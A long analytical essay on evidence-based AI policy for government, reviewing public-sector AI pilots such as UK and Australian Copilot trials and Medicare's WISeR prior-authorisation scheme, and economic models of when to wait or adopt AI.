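People who want fewer rules for AI also appeal to missing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence for the risks meets a high standard.

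Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they think that requiring it before governments act can prevent governments from getting any. Companies disclose selectively, and researchers study what is easy to measure, so the risks with the least evidence are not necessarily the smallest. They also cite a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

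Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such rules, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

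The two groups agree more than this suggests. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in either. They add that five of the group's 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that its article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the group's argument wrong.

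The distinction between process and substance seems right, and it applies to public agencies as well as developers. A ban on AI in benefit decisions would need good evidence of harm. A rule that agencies must keep a control group and publish the results needs much less evidence, because its purpose is to find out whether there is any harm. Such a rule can still burden small agencies, which have few staff to spare for research. Some process rules also fail to produce useful evidence, as ICE's inventory entry on face recognition showed. A useful rule would have to specify which outcomes an agency must measure, such as the share of refused claimants who win on appeal with and without the summary.

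## Can government use produce the missing evidence?

A rule that requires agencies to measure outcomes produces no evidence until an agency uses a tool on real cases. People who favour careful government use argue that some effects appear only in use, so a government that waits for evidence about them is relying on someone else to use the tools first.

### Why governments might be good at it

Private organisations often do go first, but outsiders may never learn what happened. One example is prior authorisation, in which a doctor must ask the insurer whether it will pay for a treatment before the patient has it. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, cites a survey of health insurers in 16 states in which 92% used AI or machine learning, planned to, or planned to explore it. Freedom-of-information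 law does not cover a private insurer's files. When Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, began its own trial of AI in prior authorisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing. Cohen (2026) describes them in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

Governments also hold records of what happened to people afterwards. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, from the health-policy research group KFF, drew on every traditional Medicare claim from 2019 to 2025. Medicare pays for both injections and surgery, so its records can show whether patients who went without an injection later needed surgery, which a software company would struggle to find out.

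Government agencies also handle enough cases to detect small effects. Few researchers could obtain the 39,000 disability claims per group needed to detect a one-percentage-point change. An agency that decides a million claims a year, and chooses at random which files come with an AI summary, would have enough in about a month. However, examiners may carry habits they pick up from the summaries over to the other files, which would hide part of the effect. The agency could randomise examiners instead, but it would then need more claims, because decisions by the same examiner resemble each other. With $m$ claims per examiner and a correlation $\rho$ between the decisions on any two of them, the required number of claims grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 100 claims per examiner and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about three, so the trial would take about three months.

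Public bodies also have to answer to legislatures and courts, and officials who have used AI may be better at regulating and buying it. The US health department, HHS, planned a pilot on this reasoning in June 2026. Nextgov's *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’* (2026) quotes the department's aim of gathering "operational evidence that cannot be obtained from paper market research alone". The benefit to regulation is the least certain part of the argument, since an official who drafts emails with a chatbot learns very little about how one would affect disability claims.

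### Pilots of office assistants

Most of the published results concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses large language models to draft, summarise and search inside programs such as Word and Outlook. In the last three months of 2024, the UK government gave it to 20,000 employees in 12 organisations. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure comes from a survey with 7,115 replies, in which people estimated their savings by choosing one of several ranges, the lowest being under five minutes and the highest over an hour. The analysts used the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. They had no control group and could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

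Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a 7.4-hour day, so a team of 17 caseworkers would gain the equivalent of one more. If that were happening, a department should be able to see it in the number of cases it closes, which the trial didn't measure.

The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences and did its own, more sceptical evaluation. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), staff kept a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. In the 300 usable diaries, the evaluators counted the time spent on a task as a loss if nobody used the output, or if the person did the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss.

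The evaluators also watched eleven people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They took longer over data analysis and got more of it wrong, although the diaries had reported that Copilot saved time on it. They finished slides almost eight minutes sooner but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 without Copilot. Eleven people are too few to settle anything about Copilot, but the conflicting results for data analysis are a good reason to distrust diary reports. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though this was not a key aim of the evaluation.

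The department could have run a much better study at little extra cost. It gave about 30% of the licences to randomly chosen staff to make the participants more representative. If it had compared their work with that of staff who missed out in the draw, it would have had a randomised trial.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users at the department that runs Britain's benefits system. After adjusting for differences in their jobs and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the evaluation had no measurements from before the trial, so some of the difference may be due to keener staff receiving licences. Frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, received none,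 so the trial provided no evidence about how Copilot affects claimants.

Australia's national trial had similar weaknesses. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) covers about 5,765 licences for staff who volunteered from 56 agencies. At the end, 86% wanted to keep Copilot and 69% thought it made them faster, though only a third used it daily. The trial also found that 61% of managers could not confidently tell which work came from Copilot, which bears on safety because those managers would not know what to check.

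The Australian Treasury's own 14-week trial of Copilot had less favourable results, partly because the evaluators asked staff beforehand what they expected. TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government* reports that only 6% expected to get little or no use from it, but 59% did. Copilot could still have been worth buying, because iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* reports that the licence would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work.

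In a Pennsylvania pilot of ChatGPT that began in 2024 with 175 state employees, participants estimated that they saved 95 minutes on each day they used it.

Departments ran these trials mainly to decide whether an assistant was worth the fee, and staff time is a reasonable measure for that. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, most of the tasks were low-stakes, and the trials collected no data on people outside the office. Some officials have noticed the problem. In FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026), Patrick Newbold, the agency's chief information officer, is pleased that roughly 80% of staff use AI but questions whether the figure matters.

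### Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation

WISeR, the Medicare trial, affects patients directly. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. It covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment that CMS thinks doctors overuse, such as steroid injections into the spine and some knee surgery for arthritis. A doctor who doesn't request approval in advance faces a review before Medicare pays. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

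A private company in each state uses AI to handle the requests, and a human clinician must review every refusal. EFF points out that little is known about the companies' AI systems, so it's unclear how much they rely on general-purpose models.

Much of the planned design is good. CMS admitted that the evidence for this use of AI was "nascent". It planned to audit decisions, survey doctors and patients, and pay for an independent evaluation. It also proposed to look for signs of harm to patients, such as more painkiller prescriptions, emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Medicare has checked for such harm before. A 2021 evaluation of prior authorisation for repeated ambulance trips found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths.

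The payment scheme is harder to defend. CMS pays each company a percentage of the money Medicare saves on requests that never lead to a paid claim. It first reduces the savings by the share of such claims that Medicare used to refuse anyway, and it takes the payment back if a patient wins on appeal. A low quality score also reduces the payment, but only by 5–10%, according to the records EFF obtained. A company whose extra refusals increased its savings by 20% would still earn 8% more after a 10% cut. CMS can dismiss a company that does this, but only if it detects the extra refusals.

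The first comparative results appeared in October 2026, in a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises its findings for the first six months. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six WISeR states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%. Untargeted treatments did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that something else caused the declines.

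WISeR has already shown an effect on the public, which none of the Copilot trials did. The fall among Medicare patients was probably larger than the study's estimate, because its data included patients the scheme does not cover. CMS had chosen states with high rates of these treatments, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, but this is less likely because the rates had been high for a long time.

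Whether the fall was good for patients is much less clear. If most of the injections they didn't get would have been useless, patients avoided a needle and taxpayers saved money. But some of those patients could have been in pain and needed one. Counting procedures can't distinguish these cases, but CMS also plans to measure patients' health, which might.

The comparison also can't isolate the AI's contribution, because patients in Ohio face prior authorisation with AI, while patients in most other states face neither for these treatments. Prior authorisation reduces spending even without AI. CMS says it helped to cut Medicare's half-yearly spending on five outpatient services from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. To measure the AI's effect separately, some states would have to apply the same rules with only human reviewers. Ohio's results are also harder to interpret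 because, about a month before the launch, its contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was finished.

There is also early evidence about how the process worked. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that in Texas about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the initial refusals. If both figures cover the same requests, physicians reversed more than half of those refusals. Their review evidently made a difference, but patients had to wait for it. In the records, one request went unanswered for 83 days, against a target of 72 hours. The Office of Sen. Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* gives data from 16 Washington State hospitals that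 also point to longer waits. Both EFF and Cantwell oppose the way the scheme works, and people with complaints are more likely to submit reports. These sources are good evidence that serious delays happened, but weaker evidence of how many patients were harmed.

### Newer pilots at the US health department

HHS's planned pilot goes beyond chat and summaries to include agents, which carry out tasks with several steps. According to Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026), each vendor would serve up to 1,000 "power users", with an option for 10,000, and HHS would compare the results before making a larger purchase. It wants to know which tasks staff use the models for, what security the models need, and how to measure consumption in units that apply to every vendor. This should make HHS a better buyer. But the stated aims don't include measuring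 the quality of the department's decisions or the effects on patients, and comparing vendors won't show whether using any of their models is better than working without AI.

The department also uses AI to black out private information in records that the public requests, Robles (2026) reported on 30 November in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence") states that the system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours, with an error rate below 5% so far, and that human analysts approve every suggestion. In the pages that staff checked by hand, the system had missed no names or addresses. But it made 148,813 redactions, more than eleven a page, and a journalist who requested the records would want to know how many were unnecessary. The overview does not give separate error rates for missed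 private information and unnecessary redactions, or compare the results with redaction by staff.

The table compares the pilots.

| Pilot | Control group | Main outcome | Effects on the public | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government Copilot | No | Self-reported time | Not measured | Yes |
| Business and Trade Copilot | Five people, for set tasks | Mostly self-reported time | Not measured | Yes |
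| Work and Pensions Copilot | Yes, but not random | Self-reported time, satisfaction and quality | Not measured | Yes |
| Australian government Copilot | No | Self-reported speed and quality | Not measured | Yes |
| Pennsylvania ChatGPT | No | Self-reported time | Not measured | Yes |
| WISeR | Other states, in an outside study | Measured number of treatments | Amount of care, but not yet health | An outside study, and records released after a lawsuit |
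| HHS redaction | None reported | Measured speed and errors | Not reported | Selected figures |
| HHS advanced models | Planned between vendors only | Use of the models | Not among the stated aims | Not yet |

### What turns use into evidence

A useful pilot would measure effects that matter to the public and publish the results. The British and Australian governments published their Copilot results, but had measured little that people outside an office would notice. Much of what the public knows about Medicare's trial, which concerns something patients care about a great deal, came from a lawsuit.

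To produce the missing evidence, government use needs a comparison that isolates the effect of the AI. The Magenta Book, the UK government's general evaluation handbook, has a supplement on AI interventions that advises departments to plan the evaluation before they deploy a tool and to randomise where they can. Randomising is often easier than officials assume. If every office will eventually get the disability summariser, the department can choose by lottery which offices get it first and use the others as the control group until their turn comes. Penda Health randomised clinicians who were treating patients at its Nairobi clinics, so a government department can probably randomise caseworkers.

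The pilot should also measure outcomes that matter to the people the decisions affect, such as wrong refusals and waiting times for the summariser, and pain and later illness for WISeR. The agency should name the main outcome in advance. If it tests 20 outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the tool affects none of them, it can still expect one to look significant by chance, and it is likely to publicise that one.

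Someone with no stake in the tool's success should do the analysis. The Government Digital Service ran its Copilot trial as part of an initiative to drive AI adoption. At HHS, the contractor in the advanced-model pilot would both report on usage and recommend how the department should buy AI in future, according to a listing on HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Neprash and Barnett, by contrast, could study WISeR without CMS's help because they had another source of data. The evaluator may not need to be fully separate from the agency using the tool. The lukewarm Treasury evaluation came from the Australian Centre for Evaluation, a part of the Treasury whose job is evaluation.

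Agencies should commit, before they know a trial's results, to publishing them by a fixed date. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid one. Members of Congress shouldn't have to ask for basic results from a trial on the public, but in June 2026, 31 House Democrats wrote to CMS to request figures from WISeR on approvals, refusals, appeals and waiting times in each state (Becker's, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*; Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

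Finally, someone must have the power to stop the pilot and know in advance what would make them use it. CMS has that power and took milder steps early on. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that between January and March CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusal, and made one of them, Virtix, submit a plan to correct its work. Two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. If CMS had published a limit, such as the share of late answers at which it would suspend a company, patients and companies would have known when it would act.

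All this costs too much to be justified for an assistant that tidies up emails. A survey is enough to find out whether staff like it. The stricter conditions should apply when the AI influences what someone receives from the state. US rules currently let an agency call such a use a pilot without having a control group or publishing results.

### Pilots that create their own supporters

Sceptics object that a pilot is rarely a neutral test, because the agency expands it whatever the results. By the time the results arrive, staff are used to the tool, the vendor has a contract to protect and a minister has praised it in public.

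In the UK trial, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot, a figure that reflects how hard it would be to remove as well as how much people like it. In a statement to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister called the trial a "landmark" with a "robust methodology" and promised that the findings would be published shortly. Microsoft and the government team that ran the trial presented the results in a webinar, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, and Microsoft's publicity described the 26 minutes as "just the beginning". In the United States, a CMS planning document from June 2025, six months before WISeR started, listed cancer treatment and air ambulances among the services WISeR might add later.

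Advocates of pilots can reply that giving a tool to everyone at once is often worse, because it creates a larger group of supporters and leaves the agency with no control group to use in answering them. This is a good reply to people who want immediate adoption, but not to those who want to wait, since an agency that hasn't started has no users to disappoint. Supporters can also be right about a tool's value. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodiverse staff were more likely than other staff to recommend Copilot, and one user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". The department should count their wish to keep it as a benefit.

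A better approach is to make ending the pilot the default. Licences can lapse on a set date unless someone reviews the published results and decides to renew them. The UK trial was temporary, and its organisers thought this might have discouraged some people from learning to use Copilot, so an end date can make a tool look less useful than it is. That drawback seems acceptable when the tool affects people's benefits or medical care. Legislatures can also set conditions for expansion. The law under which CMS runs WISeR does this, and the evaluation has to inform CMS about the effects on cost and quality of care.

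Pilots also create opponents. Doctors, patients' advocates and Democrats in Congress campaigned against WISeR. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that a Senate attempt to end it in July 2026 failed along party lines. Senators on both sides voted without a comparative study, the first of which came three months later.

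## When do economic models favour waiting, and when use?

Whether an agency should wait or learn through use depends largely on how a harm would be discovered and whether the agency could reverse its decision to use AI. Economists have built models with an explicit assumption about each, so anyone can change an assumption and see how the result changes. The models are too simple to determine what an agency should do with a disability summariser, but they help identify what it would need to find out first.

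### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses, which would emerge at an unknown date in a "disaster". After a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and each has a probability $\eta$ of being unable to switch back. This probability represents irreversibility in the model.

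In the model, people learn by waiting. Their knowledge depends only on how much time has passed, so nobody can speed up the learning by using the technology more. People start with a probability $m$ that a disaster is coming, and lower it as years pass without one. If a disaster that is coming arrives at rate $\lambda$, their estimate falls at a rate of $\lambda m(1-m)$ a year. For example, if they start at 20% and would expect a coming disaster to take 20 years on average to arrive, 20 quiet years would lower their estimate to about 8%.

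A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is $m\lambda\eta$ multiplied by everything the sector would lose in future if it were stuck. At first $m$ is high, so only the sectors with the least potential damage should switch, with the others following as the danger looks less likely. For a government, this would mean letting staff draft newsletters with a model years before using it in asylum interviews.

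A technology that improves faster should eventually be adopted more slowly if its potential damage is large and grows with its capabilities. One reason is that a more capable technology does more harm to sectors that cannot stop using it. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

In the paper's example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The chance of a disaster starts at 20%, half of the sectors would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The formula also implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years at the slower rate and nine at the faster one, so with faster improvement, adoption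 should start sooner but finish later.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right values are hugely uncertain. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that the result about faster improvement reverses if the damage stays constant as the technology improves. It also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

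They argue that the harms people fear from AI mostly grow with its capabilities. That seems plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but less so for omissions by a summariser. A better model should leave out fewer important facts, although examiners may check its summaries less carefully.

In this model, unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Banning its use in the most dangerous sectors until a set date would be better than having no rules. This gives some support to laws that treat high-risk uses separately, such as the EU AI Act, as long as the regulator can tell roughly where the damage would be greatest.

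For public services, the weakest assumption is that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. That is reasonable for deepfakes, which need only a few malicious users. But some harms in public services appear only with use, since a faulty summary can't lead to a claimant losing a benefit until an examiner reads it. A single agency can still learn by waiting if other agencies or countries go first and publish their results. If they all wait, they can learn only from research.

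### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms are discovered through use ("learning by doing"). His model has two periods, and in each a planner decides how much of the possible use to allow, from none to all. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the first period equals the share of use allowed in that period, $x$. Allowing a tenth of possible use therefore reveals the harm with probability 10%, while full use always reveals it and no use never does.

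Suppose that full use of a technology for one period brings a benefit $b=1$. With probability $m$ the technology is harmful, in which case full use also does damage $d=4$, for a net loss of 3. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If nobody could learn more about whether the technology is harmful, the expected value of a period's full use would be $1-4m$, so the planner should adopt the technology only if $m$ is below $b/d=0.25$.

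Now suppose that use is reversible, so the planner can choose any amount in the second period, whatever happened in the first. Full use in the first period settles the question. If the technology is harmless, which has probability $1-m$, the planner keeps it and gains another 1. If it is harmful, the planner stops and gets nothing in the second period. The total expected value is

$$1-4m+0.9(1-m)=1.9-4.9m,$$

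which is positive as long as $m$ is below about 0.39. In general, the threshold is $(1+\delta)b/(d+\delta b)$, where $\delta$ is the weight on the second period.

At $m=0.3$, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 in the second, for a total of 0.43. The technology is probably harmless, but the possible damage is large enough to cause an expected loss in the first period. The planner should still adopt it in full, because of what full use would reveal. Partial use is never better here, because the reduction in the first period's expected loss doesn't make up for the lower chance of discovering a harm.

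These thresholds are calculated from the expected values because two formulas printed in the 2024 manuscript do not match its algebra. Its formula for the reversible case has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to 0.61, even though full use already has an expected value of −0.55 at $m=0.5$. The published version, Gans (2025), also concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

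### When use is irreversible

Irreversibility in Gans's model means that use in the second period cannot fall below its level in the first. If the planner allows a share $x$ at the start, there are three possible outcomes:

- The technology is harmless, and the planner expands to full use.
- It is harmful and the planner finds out, but cannot withdraw the share $x$ already in use.
- It is harmful but the planner does not find out, and expands to full use by mistake.

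Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding them up gives

$$(x+0.9)(1-4m)+2.7\,m\,x(1-x).$$

The first term is the value of starting with $x$ and then expanding, whatever happens. The second is what the planner gains from learning, which is largest at $x=1/2$. The planner learns nothing if there is no use, and learns everything under full use but can't act on it.

The best first step is $x=\tfrac12+(1-4m)/(5.4m)$, up to a maximum of 1. Full use is therefore best only if $m$ is below about 0.15, and at $m=0.25$ the best step is half. The best step shrinks to about 0.41 as $m$ approaches 0.286. Above that, the planner should not start at all, because even the best step has a negative expected value. (The manuscript's printed cutoff gives 0.33, but at $m=0.3$ the best step already has an expected loss of about 0.07.)

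The table gives the best amount of first-period use for different probabilities of harm.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | All | All | All |
| 0.20 | All | All | 69% |
| 0.28 | None | All | 42% |
| 0.35 | None | All | None |
| 0.45 | None | None | None |

When use is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious. At $m=0.20$, the planner would go straight to full use if there were nothing to learn, but should hold back almost a third of that use in case bad news arrives. A mildly pessimistic planner should use AI more than it would with nothing to learn, because partial use could produce evidence that justifies expanding later.

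The model also gives a value for reversibility. At $m=0.25$, the best plan is worth about 0.68 if use is reversible and 0.17 if it is not, so the planner should be willing to give up as much as half of a period's benefit to keep use reversible. This is relevant to Croy's objection to Collingridge that nobody can decide how much to spend on keeping a technology correctable without some idea of the likely harm. With even a rough estimate of $m$ and $d$, a benefits agency could judge whether it is worth paying examiners to read some files in full.

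### Research as an alternative to use

Economic Policy published both Gans's article and a plain-language summary of it, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. According to the summary, pausing makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during the pause or are very worried about them. Whether they can learn during a pause depends on how good the research is. Gans calls learning without use "lab learning" and models it as a fixed chance of finding a harm in each period.

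The same numbers can be used to calculate how likely the research must be to find any harm for waiting to be the better choice, although Gans does not make this comparison. At $m=0.3$, immediate full use is worth 0.43. If a period of research were certain to find any harm, waiting would be worth $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, because the planner would avoid the first period's expected loss. Waiting is worth less if the research might miss the harm, and the two options are equal when the chance of finding it is about 75%.

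Gans doubts that research works as well when AI's effects depend on how people respond to it. His example is education, where generative AI may at first make assessment harder and pupils less motivated, but could later give them new, personalised ways to learn. A school relying on short studies could therefore reject a useful tool. Short studies could also make a harmful tool look useful, as with the Turkish pupils who did better in practice but worse in the test.

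### When use reveals little

In Gans's model, full use always reveals a harm. In practice, an agency can use a tool everywhere for years without learning how it affects people. The calculation below, which is not in Gans's paper, extends the model's reversible case by assuming that full use reveals a harm only with probability $q$.

If the planner finds no harm, use continues, and with probability $m(1-q)$ that is a mistake which costs 3 in the second period. The expected value of starting with full use is now

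$$1-4m+0.9\left[(1-m)-3m(1-q)\right]=1.9-7.6m+2.7qm.$$

Setting this to zero gives a threshold of $1.9/(7.6-2.7q)$, or in general

$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{(1+\delta)d-\delta q(d-b)}.$$

| Chance that full use reveals a harm | Adopt if the probability of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.39 |

The threshold rises by about 14 percentage points if detection is certain, but by only two if the chance of detection is 20%. Without proper measurement, use therefore loses most of its value as evidence, and the argument for starting early rests almost entirely on the tool's immediate benefits.

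A trial with 39,000 disability claims in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in the success rate ($q=0.8$). Gans's model leaves out false alarms, but if the trial produced them in 5% of cases where the tool was harmless, the threshold would fall only slightly, from 0.349 to 0.344. A national rollout without a control group would affect a million people but might have almost no chance of revealing the same change.

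The amount of use can thus be a poor guide to how much an agency learns. In a commentary, Gans (2024) himself called for more small-scale experiments to find harms early enough to limit the damage, and for ways to make adoption more reversible. That is more cautious than starting with full use or none, which is optimal in the model's reversible case. The commentary seems closer to what an agency should do, because a well-designed trial can reveal much more than its share of total use suggests.

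### A limited test before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build this possibility into their model. A developer can release an AI product to everyone at once or first to a limited number of users, $n$. The chance that the first release produces useful information is

$$\pi(n)=\left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of users needed for certainty and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, the first users reveal the most. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, a test with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50% chance of being informative.

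The best policy has two stages. In the first, the regulator allows full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Otherwise, it allows a test on a limited number of users, and sets that number by weighing the value of the information against the expected harm to society. In the second stage, after the test, the regulator either approves full release or orders withdrawal. If the test produces no information, the product stays off the market, whereas an inconclusive government pilot can easily lead to expansion.

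A small test can improve the choice in Gans's example. An AI group of 39,000 claims is about 4% of a million. If we assume, optimistically, that a test of this size would settle whether the tool is harmful and that a smaller one would reveal nothing, the test's expected value is $0.04(1-4m)+0.9(1-m)$. At $m=0.3$ this is 0.62, compared with 0.43 for immediate full use. At $m=0.5$ the test still has an expected value of 0.41, while immediate full use would lose 0.55. The agency should go straight to full use if $m$ is below 0.25, test first if it is between 0.25 and about 0.89, and do neither above that.

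This favours testing so strongly because it assumes that a small sample can reveal the harm. That is plausible for wrong refusals, which happen to one claimant at a time. But if a harm appears only when every office uses the same model, $\kappa$ is the whole population and a small test cannot reveal it. Gans's model, in which finding a harm requires a lot of use, describes that situation better.

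Guerreiro and colleagues also consider whether a regulator could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of controlling release. In their model, charging for actual harm works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. But a developer who thinks its product is safe expects to pay almost nothing, and so releases it too widely. A tax set in advance would have to take into account what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. Limiting the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

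Under other assumptions, models favour making those responsible pay for harm after it occurs. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing lines of research and finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability probably deters public agencies less than it deters companies. When Australia compensated the victims of Robodebt, the money came from the government, so taxpayers paid for the officials' mistakes.

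The two-stage rule also needs a regulator who is separate from the people who are optimistic about the tool. US federal policy lets an agency's chief AI officer certify a pilot of the agency's own tool. If that official is as hopeful about the tool as the people who bought it, the officer will expect its benefits to exceed its harms, and the rule will favour full release.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing is of no use if release is irreversible. The regulator should then allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Gans gives different advice for irreversible use because his planner can still decide whether to expand it. His version seems more realistic for the summariser, because even if one office became dependent on the tool, other offices could still learn from its experience and decide not to adopt it.

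### A cap on the pace of scaling

Real agencies learn both through use and over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both by making what people know depend on a technology's scale and the date. Learning by doing is the extra information gained from a larger scale on the same date, and learning by waiting is the extra information gained from a later date at the same scale. The model represents irreversibility by allowing the scale to stay the same or grow, but never shrink.

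A company controls the technology and knows at least as much about it as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society would be, because it bears only part of the harm or receives an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or how willing it is to take risks.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is to cap how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were running the technology itself, and adjusts it as new information arrives. The company can scale up more slowly if it wants. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have.

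The regulator can safely let the company expand more slowly because the company is more eager to expand than society is. If the company still holds back, perhaps because it has seen worrying results or expects to learn more soon, society would want it to hold back too. This reasoning would fail if a company were more cautious than society, or if it delayed a useful product for commercial reasons.

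A benefits agency could apply a similar cap to claims. It might allow 10,000 summaries in the first quarter and raise the cap to 40,000 in the second only if a comparison with unassisted cases had found no increase in wrong refusals. Unlike a fixed pause, the cap would depend on the evidence. In the model, the cap can never fall because the technology cannot be withdrawn, but an agency that can withdraw it should also be willing to lower the cap.

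Slower scaling also gives people time to develop laws and technical fixes that make the technology safer, an advantage Koh and Sanguanmoo cover in an extension of their model. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. To calculate the best cap, an agency would need a probability for every piece of news that might arrive at each scale and date, and no agency has these. The model is therefore better evidence for the form of the rule than for any particular cap.

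### What the models leave out

In all four models, a technology's value depends on its total benefits and harms, not on who bears the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues explicitly set that question aside by assuming that the government could use payments to produce any distribution it wanted. But if the summariser saves taxpayers money and costs some disabled people their income, the savings don't automatically reach those people. A planner could account for this by giving more weight to harm to people who are already badly off. If the harm in Gans's example counts double, $d$ rises from 4 to 8 and the reversible threshold falls from 0.39 to 0.21. The planner then needs to be much more confident that the tool is safe, even though the evidence about it hasn't changed.

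The models account for late effects to different degrees. In Gans's example, full use reveals every harm by the end of the first period. For a slow harm, such as examiners losing their skills over several years, $q$ would be close to zero. Guerreiro and colleagues allow long-run harm to differ from short-run harm, but only by a random amount that averages zero, so early tests are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. Loss of skill would make early tests too optimistic every time, because examiners start with all the skill they acquired before the tool arrived.

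Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a side effect that becomes visible only after long enough use at a large enough scale, so neither a long, small trial nor a short, large one would reveal it. The regulator in their model can plan for such an effect only if it suspects one is possible.

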